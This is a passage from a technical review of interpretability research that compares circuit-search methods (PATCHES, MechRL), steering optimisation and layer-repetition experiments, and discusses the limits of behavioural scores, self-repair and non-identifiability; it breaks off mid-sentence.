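Mean patching did best largely because it erased the information about the operator. When the researchers mean-patched every component, sine was never among the model's top three choices. With resampling, sine was still in the top three 24% of the time, and 70% of the time when the activations came from equations with cosine instead. Addition and multiplication stayed in the top three 99–100% of the time under resampling, probably because they are so common that the model predicts them by default. The four circuits for those operators therefore couldn't pass the second test, and mean patching gave only empty circuits for them. But even among the four operators that the researchers tested both ways, all 8 circuits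 passed with mean patching and only 2 of 12 passed with resampling.

Accuracy has less of an advantage over logits. With mean patching, accuracy gave a smaller circuit for four of the six operators, usually by only one to three components. Van Breda and Acar prefer accuracy mainly because it measures the output a user sees.

With mean patching and accuracy as the score, PATCHES found a smaller circuit for five of six operators than a greedy search that removes components one at a time, layer by layer. For the logarithm, PATCHES kept 50 components and the greedy search kept 87. This supports searching over all components together instead of removing them in a fixed order.

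The circuits are still too large to explain much, with 47 to 91 components, or 40–78% of the encoder. Some also behave differently from the model despite passing the tests. On the held-out equations, the full model ranked the logarithm first 31% of the time. The circuit that PATCHES found using accuracy did so 66% of the time, and the one it found using logits never did, though both count among the 13 successes.

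Circuits also produced the right operator in up to 23.2% of cases where the full model had failed. Van Breda and Acar take this as evidence that the circuits are specialised for their operators. However, every test equation contains the operator, so a circuit that made the decoder more likely to output "log" whatever the input would also score well. Testing the circuits on equations without the operator would distinguish the two explanations.

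### MechRL

PATCHES starts a new search for every operator. In *MechRL*, Khadka instead trains one policy, a neural network that chooses what to remove next, and reuses it for many behaviours in GPT-2 small. The policy is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to higher rewards more likely.

At each step, the policy's input (the state) lists the edges that remain, the circuit's current faithfulness, and facts about each edge and component, such as its layer. The policy can then stop, cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, or cut all the remaining edges out of one component. Cuts are permanent. After each one, a single forward pass measures the new faithfulness,

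f = 1 − KL / KL_cut,

where KL is the circuit's divergence from the full model and KL_cut is the divergence with every edge removed. The reward for a cut is the resulting change in

Φ = (1 − k/3000) − 5 max(0, τ − f),

where k is the number of edges left and τ is a target for faithfulness. Cutting 30 edges earns 0.01. Once the circuit is below the target, losing another 0.002 of faithfulness cancels that gain.

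MechRL uses gradients as well as a behaviour score. A gradient method, EAP-IG, first reduces the graph's roughly 32,000 edges to 3,000 candidates, and the policy also receives the candidates' attribution scores as input. MechRL can't recover an edge that EAP-IG has discarded. Khadka left out induction, one of the best-studied behaviours, because a faithful circuit for it needed about 16,000 candidate edges.

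Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours: four versions each of IOI, greater-than and docstring completion. Khadka then froze it and applied it to seven behaviours outside its training set, and afterwards trained it a little further on each. The next table compares the resulting circuits with those from ACDC and from EAP-IG alone. Faithfulness is in brackets, and the target was at least 0.9.

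| Held-out behaviour | Frozen policy, edges | After further training, edges | ACDC, edges | EAP-IG, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | 628 | 390 (0.99) | 67 (0.94) | 100 (0.98) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 480 | 440 (0.94) | 163 (0.91) | 700 (0.92) |
| Acronyms | 491 | 445 (0.96) | 103 (0.94) | 100 (0.91) |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 290 (0.92) | 108 (0.93) | 3,000 (0.90) |
| Opposite syllogism | 779 | 700 (0.94) | 155 (0.92) | 2,000 (0.90) |
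| Country and capital | 753 | 650 (0.89) | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) |
| Multiple choice | 819 | 700 (0.93) | 217 (0.94) | 2,000 (0.91) |

ACDC found much smaller circuits than the policy did, including on the training behaviours. For IOI, the policy kept 1,123 edges and ACDC kept 211. The policy also takes more computation than ACDC once training is counted. Applying it to one behaviour takes about 2,500 forward passes, compared with 3,400 to 20,000 for ACDC, but the further training adds about 40,000 passes and the original training took about 600,000. Khadka acknowledges that searching separately for each behaviour gives better results, and claims only that a policy can learn to find circuits and apply what it learned to new behaviours. The best evidence for this claim is a comparison with policies trained from scratch on each held-out behaviour. Those policies had more than twice as much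 training on that behaviour, but their circuits were 1.3 to 3.3 times as large.

Khadka also checked whether the frozen policy's circuits were an artefact of the reward. Ablating a circuit from the full model brought faithfulness to between −0.05 and 0.04, so the behaviour depends on something in the circuit. Random subgraphs of the same size scored about zero, but this is a weak test because a few hundred random edges are unlikely to form a useful route from input to output.

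The circuits also contained most of the components that earlier studies had named, including all seven for gendered pronouns. But a circuit of 628 edges can involve a large share of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and Khadka doesn't report how many named components a circuit that size would contain by chance.

A more demanding baseline takes the same number of edges from the top of the EAP-IG ranking. The policy's circuit was at least as faithful as this baseline on nine of ten behaviours. Between 30% and 50% of the circuit's edges ranked below the baseline's cutoff, and removing them usually lowered faithfulness, so measuring the actual score corrected some errors in the gradient estimates. However, Khadka used only 20 prompt pairs per behaviour and describes no separate prompts for testing the finished circuits.

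### Optimising steering coefficients

Behavioural search can also look for interventions that improve a model's behaviour. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv.

Researchers often compute v by averaging the difference in activations between prompts that express a trait, such as politeness, and prompts that express its opposite. The coefficient α sets how strongly v is applied.

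Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, searched for the best layer and coefficient for each trait. In each trial, the steered model wrote several answers and a second language model graded them, so testing every combination was impractical. They allowed 50 trials and used an algorithm that concentrates on settings similar to those that have scored well. Some traits responded to a wide range of settings and others only to a narrow one, so failing to steer a trait at one fixed layer is weak evidence that no single direction can control it. When they searched only the 15 layers where the activation differences agreed most in direction, they needed about 40% fewer trials to get within 5% of the best score.

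Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Adapt*, combined several existing vectors. For reasoning tasks they used five, one for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as openness and conscientiousness. The search chose five coefficients between −2 and 2, using 12 example questions that the model had answered partly rightly and partly wrongly. Its score was

J(α) = Σ_wrong [log p_α(y) − log p_0(y)] − Σ_right penalty,

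where p_α(y) and p_0(y) are the probabilities of the correct answer with and without steering. The penalty applies when steering turns a right answer into a wrong one (20, for example) or makes the model less confident in a right answer (10). Correcting an error typically earns 1 to 3 points, so a setting that gains 2 points on one question and weakens the model's confidence on another scores −8. This makes the search cautious, which matters with only 12 questions.

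Han and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and then tries the setting with the highest expected improvement. They began with 50 settings spread across the space, then ran 350 more. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on questions about Python code rose from 59.1% to 72.3%, compared with 67.0% for the best single vector. Over nine tasks and three models, the average improvement was 8.2%. However, accuracy on grammar tests fell by an average of 2.4%.

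### Control and normal use

These results show that the vectors can control the behaviour, but not that the model normally uses a representation of personality to answer questions about code. The combination for code increased conscientiousness and reduced openness, which Han and colleagues find intuitive because code calls for structured work. But on a test of social bias, the best combination gave most weight to honesty and reduced fairness. The coefficients for the same task also varied considerably between models. The names of the vectors are therefore a poor guide to how they improve the answers.

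An intervention can even produce exactly the expected output through a route the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃.

Only the third unit carries information from the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on x = 1, which gives h = (1, 0, 1), and patches in the value from x = 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the network's normal output for x = 5. The patch succeeds, even though neither patched unit normally carries information to the output,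 because patching along this direction uses the variation in the first unit to make the second nonzero.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the IOI task. They trained a direction in one of GPT-2 small's MLP layers so that patching along it would make the model behave as if the two names were swapped. This lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP layer raised it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, the 46.7% reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, going from 140.7% to 127.5%. They found both directions using gradients, but a search without gradients could also select the misleading direction, because that direction gets a good score too.

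Makelov and colleagues don't conclude that patching directions is useless. They concede that the labels in their small network are partly arbitrary, because describing the hidden units along different axes would make the misleading direction look like the real one. In GPT-2 small, the new axes would have to mix activations from different components, so the objection is weaker there.

The risk grows when an intervention produces activations that no real input would. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common types of intervention, including patching along an average difference, all moved activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if later layers ignore the change, but it can activate pathways that are normally inactive. A behavioural search keeps whatever raises the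 score, so the designer needs to limit the size of the intervention or check how far the selected intervention's activations are from natural ones.

Different directions may also produce similar behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath used different methods to extract two vectors for positive sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, but the steered texts had similar sentiment scores. However, the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

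A successful steering vector is evidence that the vector influences the model's behaviour. A circuit found by PATCHES or MechRL, like one found by ACDC, can also be evidence that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour under the conditions tested. Neither shows what a component does or which algorithm the model uses.

### When the search is worth its cost

A behavioural search usually needs hundreds or thousands of trials, each on many prompts. Attribution patching takes far less compute, so it is the better starting point when its estimates are reliable. A behavioural search can be worth the extra compute when the score has no useful gradient, as with accuracy or a grade from another language model.

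Some interventions also have no intermediate values for a gradient to follow, such as running a block of layers twice.

Behaviour scores also work well for long outputs. An intervention that changes one word also changes the text the model uses to predict the next, so a score based on a single prediction can miss much of the effect. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes a search for the attention routes behind two-digit answers. In each trial, the model generated the first digit under the intervention and then used it to generate the second, and the score counted only exact answers. The search found a small set of routes that was sufficient for the task, though not necessarily the smallest or the only one.

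Strong interactions between components are another reason to search using only a behaviour score, because scoring each component separately can miss them. But this kind of search works best when the space is small. PATCHES searched over about 6,800 pairs of components, whereas the edges of GPT-2 small form more than 500 million pairs. Han and colleagues had only five coefficients to set, and they used 400 trials. Testing every combination of nine values per coefficient would have taken 59,049.

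## Repeated layers and the claim of a reasoning circuit

One behavioural search led to a much bolder claim about mechanism than PATCHES or MechRL did. In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, David Ng (2026) reports that a language model scored higher on public benchmarks when seven of its middle layers ran twice. From the pattern of blocks that helped when repeated, Ng inferred that pretraining builds "circuits", groups of neighbouring layers that each carry out a complete step of reasoning.

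A circuit in this sense is a block of consecutive whole layers, with all their heads and MLPs. Ng's evidence is how repeating the block affects a score. Ng didn't trace connections inside the block or test it with the rest of the model ablated.

### Running a block twice

A model with N layers, numbered from 0, normally runs each layer once. For a pair (i, j), the edited model runs layers 0 to j − 1, jumps back to layer i and continues to the end. With nine layers and the pair (2, 7), the order is

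0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8.

The second pass through layers 2 to 6 uses the same weights and adds five more updates to the residual stream. Layer 2 now receives input from layer 6, which never happened in training.

Two observations made Ng think this might work. Models from 2023 could understand questions written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and answer in the same code. Goliath-120b, a community model that interleaved layers from two versions of Llama 2 70B, still wrote coherent text even though some later layers fed into earlier ones. Ng guessed that early layers translate the input into a common internal format, middle layers reason in that format, and late layers translate back.

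Qwen2-72B has 80 layers, which gives 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 possible blocks. Ng tested each one on two small probes with short answers. One had 16 arithmetic questions, such as finding the cube root of a 14-digit number, which the model had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The other used scenarios from EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence in which the model rates how strongly a character feels certain emotions.

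The arithmetic probe gave partial credit. With a for the right answer and e for the model's answer, and with zeros added to the shorter one,

score = (1 − |a − e| / max(a, e)) × (1 − difference in length / longer length).

If the right answer is 4302459, an answer of 430245 scores 0.86 and an answer of 4312459 scores 0.998. Leaving off the last digit therefore lowers the score far more than getting the third digit wrong. If repeating layers only stopped the model from ending its numbers too early, the higher score would look like an improvement in arithmetic.

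Ng plotted the results as heat maps, with the start of the block on one axis, its end on the other and the change in score as the colour. Arithmetic scores improved for a broad range of blocks that ended before about layer 60, and got worse when the block included any of the last 20 layers. The EQ map was patchier, with regions of improvement next to regions of decline. The best block for both probes together was (45, 52), which runs layers 45 to 51 twice.

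Ng applied this edit to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B and submitted the edited model to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, where it took first place. The gains Ng reports, such as 17.72% on MuSR, are relative, so they are smaller in percentage points.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score with repeated layers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 79.96 | −1.7 |
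| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 58.77 | +1.4 |
| MATH level 5 | Hard competition maths | 38.97 | +2.9 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 17.90 | +0.5 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 23.72 | +3.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | 49.20 | +0.2 |
| Average | | 44.75 | +1.1 |

Ng used none of these benchmarks in the search, so picking the best of 3,240 blocks can't have inflated these scores as it inflated the probe scores. In early 2026 the top four models on the leaderboard were all derived from this one, but other people had trained them further, so their scores don't isolate the effect of repeating the layers.

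### The search in Qwen3.5-27B

Ng's follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, repeats the search in a newer model with 64 layers. The best single block to repeat, as measured on the small probes, was layers 24 to 34. Repeating it raised the arithmetic score by 0.120 and the EQ score by 0.090, on scales from 0 to 1. Ng then tested 3,024 combinations of blocks using a beam search, which extends the best candidates and keeps the top 24 at each stage.

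Ng then trained a surrogate model, which predicts a configuration's score using little compute, on 4,411 measured configurations. Its ranking of 232 others agreed closely with the measured ranking (a rank correlation of 0.93). Ng used the surrogate to score two million candidates and measured the 100 most promising.

Ng then retested 397 of the best configurations from all the searches on 120 new arithmetic questions and 139 EQ scenarios. The highest combined gain fell from 0.240 on the small probes to 0.129. Some of this drop is what one would expect after choosing winners on 16 questions of each kind, though the new arithmetic questions also had a different mix of operations. Four configurations offered the best trade-off between size and score:

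| Layers repeated | Arithmetic gain | EQ gain |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.018 | 0.095 |
| 31–33 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 30–34 | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| 26–33 | 0.028 | 0.101 |

Repeating layer 33 alone gives 94% of the largest EQ gain in the table. On the small probe of 16 scenarios, repeating a single layer never raised the EQ score by more than 0.013, so the probe was too small to reveal this effect.

### Devstral and CircuitProbe

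*Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training* reports an independent replication on Devstral-24B. With layers 12 to 14 repeated, the model got 38 of 50 logical deduction questions right instead of 11. This difference is too large to be due to chance, even allowing for the search over blocks. The gains on grade-school maths (24 to 32 of 50) and on writing code (36 to 39) could be due to chance. The post reports no losses, though its author later found small ones in a fuller run.

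*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) tries to predict which blocks are good to repeat without a sweep. The method runs 10 to 50 short texts through a model and measures how much each layer changes the residual stream. It picks early blocks where the size of the change settles and late blocks where the change is unusually large. Panuganti then repeated layers in six models and tested them on 250 reasoning questions.

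| Model | Parameters | Correct before | Correct after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 100 | 106 | +2.4 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 41 | 66 | +10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 150 | 151 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 123 | 135 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 132 | 118 | −5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 126 | 122 | −1.6 |

Panuganti concludes that repetition helps small models and harms those with 7 billion parameters or more. But if each score came from a separate sample of 250 questions, sampling error alone would typically produce a difference of about 11 correct answers at 50% accuracy. By that rough standard, only TinyLlama's gain is clear. The actual sampling error is probably smaller, because both versions of a model answered the same questions.

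Ng's results at 72 billion parameters also contradict the rule that repetition harms large models. Ng suspects that repetition works better in larger models, since they may separate their functions more cleanly. However, the two studies also differ in which blocks they tested. Ng tested every block and chose one in the middle of the model. Panuganti tested only 10 blocks in Qwen2.5-7B and 12 in Mistral-7B, and the best block in each was near the start. A middle block that Panuganti didn't test might have helped.

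### Picking the best of twelve

Although Mistral-7B's benchmark score fell, repeating layers 2 to 4 raised its score on a small reasoning probe from 29.4% to 70.6%. Panuganti doesn't give the size of the probe, but these percentages match 5 and 12 correct answers out of 17. The other reported results are also consistent with 17 questions, since 94.1% is 16 out of 17 and a change of 5.9 points is one question.

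Suppose that repeating a block made no difference to the model's ability, and that each of the 12 edited models had a 5/17 chance of getting each question right, independently of the others. The number correct, X, then follows a binomial distribution, and the expected score of the best model is

E(best) = Σ [1 − P(X ≤ k)¹²], summed over k = 0 to 16, ≈ 8.15.

That is 3.15 more correct answers than the original model gave, a gain of about 18 points from luck alone. The observed gain was 41 points. The chance that a single edited model would get 12 or more right is 0.054%, and the chance that at least one of 12 would is about 0.6%. So picking the best of 12 could explain a good part of the gain, but probably not all of it.

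The calculation assumes that the 12 models' scores are independent and that the starting accuracy is known. The models share most of their weights and answered the same questions, so their scores probably varied less than independent scores would, in which case luck would add less than 18 points. But 17 questions are too few to establish the starting accuracy, so the calculation could also understate the effect of luck. If the true accuracy were 40%, a score of 5 out of 17 would be unremarkable, and the chance that the best of the 12 models would get at least 12 right would rise to 12%.

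If CircuitProbe had predicted this block before the sweep, the result would need no correction for the choice of block. Panuganti calls the block the method's top prediction, but the paper's list of predictions gives layers 3 to 5 for this model. Panuganti also developed the scoring rule partly by studying blocks already known to work.

A much larger search shows how misleading selection can be. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) searched separately for each maths question for a program, a set of skipped and repeated blocks, that would make the model answer correctly. In Qwen3-8B, they found one for 88.5% of the easiest questions, while the unmodified model answered 48.2% correctly. But the search used the correct answers to determine which programs worked. When they chose a single program using other questions and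 applied it to every test question, it scored 48.2%, the same as the unmodified model.

The programs do more than add random variation, though. Averaged over six models, at least one of a fixed set of five programs was right on 43% of test questions, while at least one of five answers sampled from the unmodified model was right on 37%.

### From a gain to a unit that reasons

Ng's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

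1. Repeating the block makes the model reason better.
2. The gain needs the whole block, and neither a part of it nor a larger block will do.
3. Therefore the block is a unit that performs a complete reasoning operation.

The evidence that test scores improved is fairly good, but it is less certain that better scores mean better reasoning. Ng's 72-billion-parameter model improved slightly on five benchmarks that the search hadn't used, and the improvement in Devstral was large.

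The evidence that the gain needs the whole block is mixed. In Qwen2-72B, running a single middle layer several times almost always worsened the scores. In GLM-4.7, Ng examined blocks starting at layer 35 and found that arithmetic improved only when the end position was between 43 and 46. Ng, writing as dnhkng in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, summed up the finding as "Only circuit-sized blocks of ~7 layers work."

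Ng's later results don't fit this summary. In Qwen3.5-27B, repeating one layer gives most of the gain, and Ng interprets that layer as the core of a small circuit. But if a single layer is enough, the gain doesn't depend on a sequence of steps across layers. The arithmetic map for Qwen2-72B also fits poorly, because repeating blocks of many sizes helped.

Panuganti describes the boundaries as precise to within one layer, but the sweeps of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B moved the block five layers at a time, so they couldn't test this. The supposedly sharp drop between two blocks in Qwen2.5-7B was from 17 correct answers on the reasoning probe to 16. Mistral-7B provides better evidence, because extending the block from layers 2–4 to layers 2–6 cut the score from 12 correct answers to 4.

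Even a sharp boundary wouldn't establish that the repeated layers form a reasoning circuit. Moving the end of a block changes both which layers repeat and the new connection from the block's last layer back to its first. The heat map may therefore show which layers can process each other's output. Ng suspects that this connection is a weak point and that fine-tuning the layers on either side would improve the model.

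The evidence also doesn't show that pretraining formed the units. Panuganti found that CircuitProbe predicted blocks in similar positions in two models trained for reasoning and in the model families they came from. But these predictions come from activation statistics, and Panuganti doesn't report repeating the blocks in the two reasoning models.

### Other explanations

If the middle layers share a common format, a model could tolerate repeated layers without having any reasoning units. Westerhoff and colleagues compared the layers of Qwen3-8B by converting the residual stream after each one into a distribution over next tokens. The distributions changed sharply at layer 6, and repeating or skipping a block that crossed this boundary made accuracy collapse. The best block to repeat was layers 18 to 22.

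Ng also found signs of a shared format. For most of the depth of Qwen3.5-27B, the vector for an English sentence was closer to the vector for its Chinese translation than to that of an English sentence with different content. Ng reports that sentences with different content became negatively correlated after subtracting the average of the four test sentences, and takes this as a sign that the model actively separates content from language. But subtracting the average of four vectors makes them add up to zero, so some negative correlation is unavoidable. A shared format explains why repeating layers does little damage, but not why it raises the scores.

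Iterative refinement could explain the gain. On this account, each middle layer slightly improves the same running prediction, and a repeat adds more of these small steps. Ng rejected the idea because repeating one layer didn't help, an objection that the result for layer 33 weakens. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, tested it more directly. When they ran blocks of Gemma 2 2B three times, accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, fell for every possible block. They then averaged the state after each pass with the earlier ones. For a single extra pass F, this gives

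ĥ = (h + F(h)) / 2 = h + (F(h) − h) / 2,

so the model takes half of the extra step. With averaging, accuracy on WinoGrande rose from 68.75% to 69.53%, and on grade-school maths from 25.02% to 26.00%. Random noise of the same size lowered the two scores to 68.51% and 24.79%. The direction of the change therefore seems to matter. However, each gain is smaller than its standard error of about 1.2 to 1.3 points, and Lys and colleagues chose the block on WinoGrande. Across the benchmarks, most scores rose for the two Gemma models, but the results for Llama 3 8B were mixed.

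*Evolving Loop Programs* (2026) also reports a modest gain from a much more flexible search. A language model wrote and revised code that controls which blocks of Qwen3-4B repeat and how each pass updates the state. Accuracy on 4,145 questions rose from 63.81% to 65.48%.

The strongest support for iterative computation comes from models that start small and grow during training by copying their middle layers. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) studied these models in *From Growing to Looping*. Repeating a middle block at inference as much as doubled the models' accuracy on some simple reasoning tasks, such as finding the value of c after "a=3, b=8, c=a", although they had never been trained to run a block repeatedly. The contribution of attention also rose and fell in a four-layer cycle, which matched the size of the copied blocks. So in these models a block can contain different steps and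 still be useful to repeat, which makes Ng's units compatible with iterative refinement. The result doesn't show that ordinary training produces such blocks.

In a comment on the Devstral post, 4bpp suggests that later training may have damaged the model's reasoning and that repeating certain layers helps by disrupting the mechanism responsible. If so, skipping those layers should help too. Westerhoff and colleagues found that skipping layers before about layer 25 was harmful in Qwen3-8B, which counts against this explanation for layers 18 to 22. The same comparison for Devstral would be more informative because its gain from repeated layers was much larger.

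Finally, repeating layers can change how a model presents its answer. Westerhoff and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens. On the second-hardest of five sets of maths questions, one fixed program raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 16.6% to 33.5% because the model now gave its answer within the limit. They also re-examined an earlier system that chooses a program for each question, and found that its gains came from correcting the format of answers.

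This could apply to Devstral. Guessing among five options would score about 20% on logical deduction, and the unmodified model scored 22%, which is surprisingly low for a model of its size. The model may have reasoned badly, or the scoring software may have failed to recognise many of its answers. Reading the answers marked wrong would help show which happened.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

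The explanations predict different results for the following experiments on a block that helps.

| Experiment | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Leave out one inner layer on the second pass, keeping the block's first and last layers | If the gain disappears whichever layer is missing, the block works as a unit. If most of it remains, refinement is more likely. |
| Skip the block entirely | If accuracy rises, the block contains a harmful step. |
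| Replace the change made by the second pass with its average over other questions | If the gain remains, the repeat acts like a steering vector and computes nothing specific to the question. |
| Remove the length limit and grade answers by content | If the gain disappears, the repeat improved the format or timing of answers. |
| Add noise of the same size instead of a second pass | If accuracy rises as much, the content of the second pass doesn't matter. |

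The first experiment keeps the new connection between the block's end and its start unchanged. In Ng's sweep, this connection changed every time the block changed. All five experiments need held-out questions.

Even if the block passed the test as a unit, its individual steps would remain unknown. Ng compares these steps to a recipe in which one layer might break a representation into parts and the next might find relations between those parts. Testing this account would require interchange interventions on the parts and relations.

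## What a behaviour score cannot settle in principle

Further experiments could distinguish between the explanations of Ng's result. The problem is harder when two accounts of a model predict exactly the same scores, because more measurements of those scores can't show which account is right. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and it can occur in a model with only two components.

### OR, AND and addition

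Suppose the input x is 0 or 1, and components A and B each copy it. The output is Y = A OR B, which is 1 if at least one component is 1. The clean input is x = 1 and the corrupted input is x = 0, so a component outside the circuit has the value 0. The next table shows the output for the clean input, with AND and addition for comparison.

| Circuit | A OR B | A AND B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
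| {B} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B}, the full model | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Every output is 0 for the corrupted input, so a circuit is perfectly faithful if it matches the last row. With AND or addition, only {A, B} is faithful. With OR, {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all faithful. In the OR case, minimality rules out {A, B} and leaves {A} and {B} tied, although both components feed the output.

Patching single components gives more information. The next table lists five accounts of how Y depends on A and B, and the output each predicts when a researcher noises a component (sets it to 0 in the clean run) or denoises it (sets it to 1 in the corrupted run).

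| Account | Clean run | Noise A | Noise B | Denoise A | Denoise B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y = B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first four accounts all predict Y = x on ordinary inputs, so observing the model can't distinguish them, but patching it can. If the model computes OR, noising A leaves the output at 1, which contradicts Y = A. Noising B also leaves it at 1, which contradicts Y = B.

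Noising alone would not have been enough. It finds both components in the AND and addition models, because corrupting either one lowers the output, but it misses both in the OR model, where either one is enough. Denoising finds both components in the OR and addition models but misses both in the AND model, where restoring one doesn't help while the other is still corrupted.

### Combining noising and denoising

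Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this difference to classify the edges of a circuit. They run a search once with noising and once with denoising, then label edges that only noising finds as AND, edges that only denoising finds as OR, and edges that both find as "adders". The two searches have to return about the same number of edges. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include adder edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the method will mislabel them as AND.

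They tested the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or both of the edges into a component. The next table gives their example of each gate, with the gate's effect on the output measured as a change in KL divergence.

| Edges kept | AND | OR | Adder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| First only | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Second only | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

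The labels also fit what Wang and colleagues found by hand. OR edges into a component mostly come from heads of the same class, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. AND edges mostly come from heads of different classes.

To build a more complete circuit, Chen and colleagues rank edges by their noising and denoising effects together, which at most doubles the computation a search needs. They test completeness by removing the circuit from the model and checking how much of the behaviour is left. After they removed 1,000 edges that EAP had chosen by noising, GPT-2 small still got 39% of IOI prompts right. It got 29% right when the edges were chosen by denoising and 26% when they were chosen by both, so most of the improvement came from denoising. Circuits found by denoising alone were less faithful, but the combined circuits were at least about as faithful as those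 found by noising.

EAP gains the most. It scores each edge with all the others intact, so in the noising direction it misses every edge of an OR gate, while ACDC keeps one.

For some gates, neither noising nor denoising a single component reveals that it matters. For example, a gate might take three copies of the input and output Y = 1 if at least two of them are 1. If all three are 1, noising one leaves two 1s, so the output stays at 1. If all three are 0, denoising one gives a single 1, so the output stays at 0. A researcher would have to patch two components at once to detect them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other gates exist, such as exclusive or (XOR), which their comparison of two circuits can't identify.

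### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

In the OR model, both copies are always active. In language models, a later component can also change its output when an earlier one is missing, as the IOI backup heads do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model recalling facts.

Researchers compared two measures on 1,209 prompts. A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with all other layers' outputs fixed. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the researchers replace the layer's output with values from other prompts and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It would be expected to be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output could also disrupt later layers.

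Two changes compensated for the lost logit. A later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing an attention layer that adds 1.0 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation, and nearly all of the response came from the MLPs. So at that depth the model compensated mostly by suppressing the answer less, rather than through a backup component.

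McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show why ablation can't separate these cases. Let the output be y = a + f, where a normally equals some value u. There are two ways to make y independent of a:

- Self-repair: f is 0 when a = u, and u when a is missing. The output is always u.
- Erasure: f = −a. The output is always 0.

Ablating a component can leave the behaviour score unchanged because the component does nothing, because another component takes over its role, or because another component cancels its output. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to measure activations inside the model as well as the behaviour score.

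In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several models on ordinary text. They found self-repair in many late heads, but it was partial and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the model overcorrected and predicted the right word more strongly without the head.

Possibly 30% of the repair comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides everything else by a smaller factor S′. If D is the head's direct effect and its replacement contributes nothing, the change in the logit is

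(S/S′ − 1) × logit − (S/S′) × D.

If a logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's effect, even though no other component has taken over the head's job.

Layers also cancel each other's output when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, a layer's contribution pointed partly against that of the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer's contribution pointed more strongly against it. When they removed it completely, the next layer often added some of it back. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes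 those that don't fit the context, but haven't tested this directly. If they are right, an activation can contain information that the model is about to discard. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, so the most studied circuits may not show how common cancellation is in newer models.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations meet the usual criteria. They trained networks on Boolean functions, using networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They tested two strategies. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for the parts of the network that carry out its steps.

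Neither strategy gave a unique answer. In one network that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, they found:

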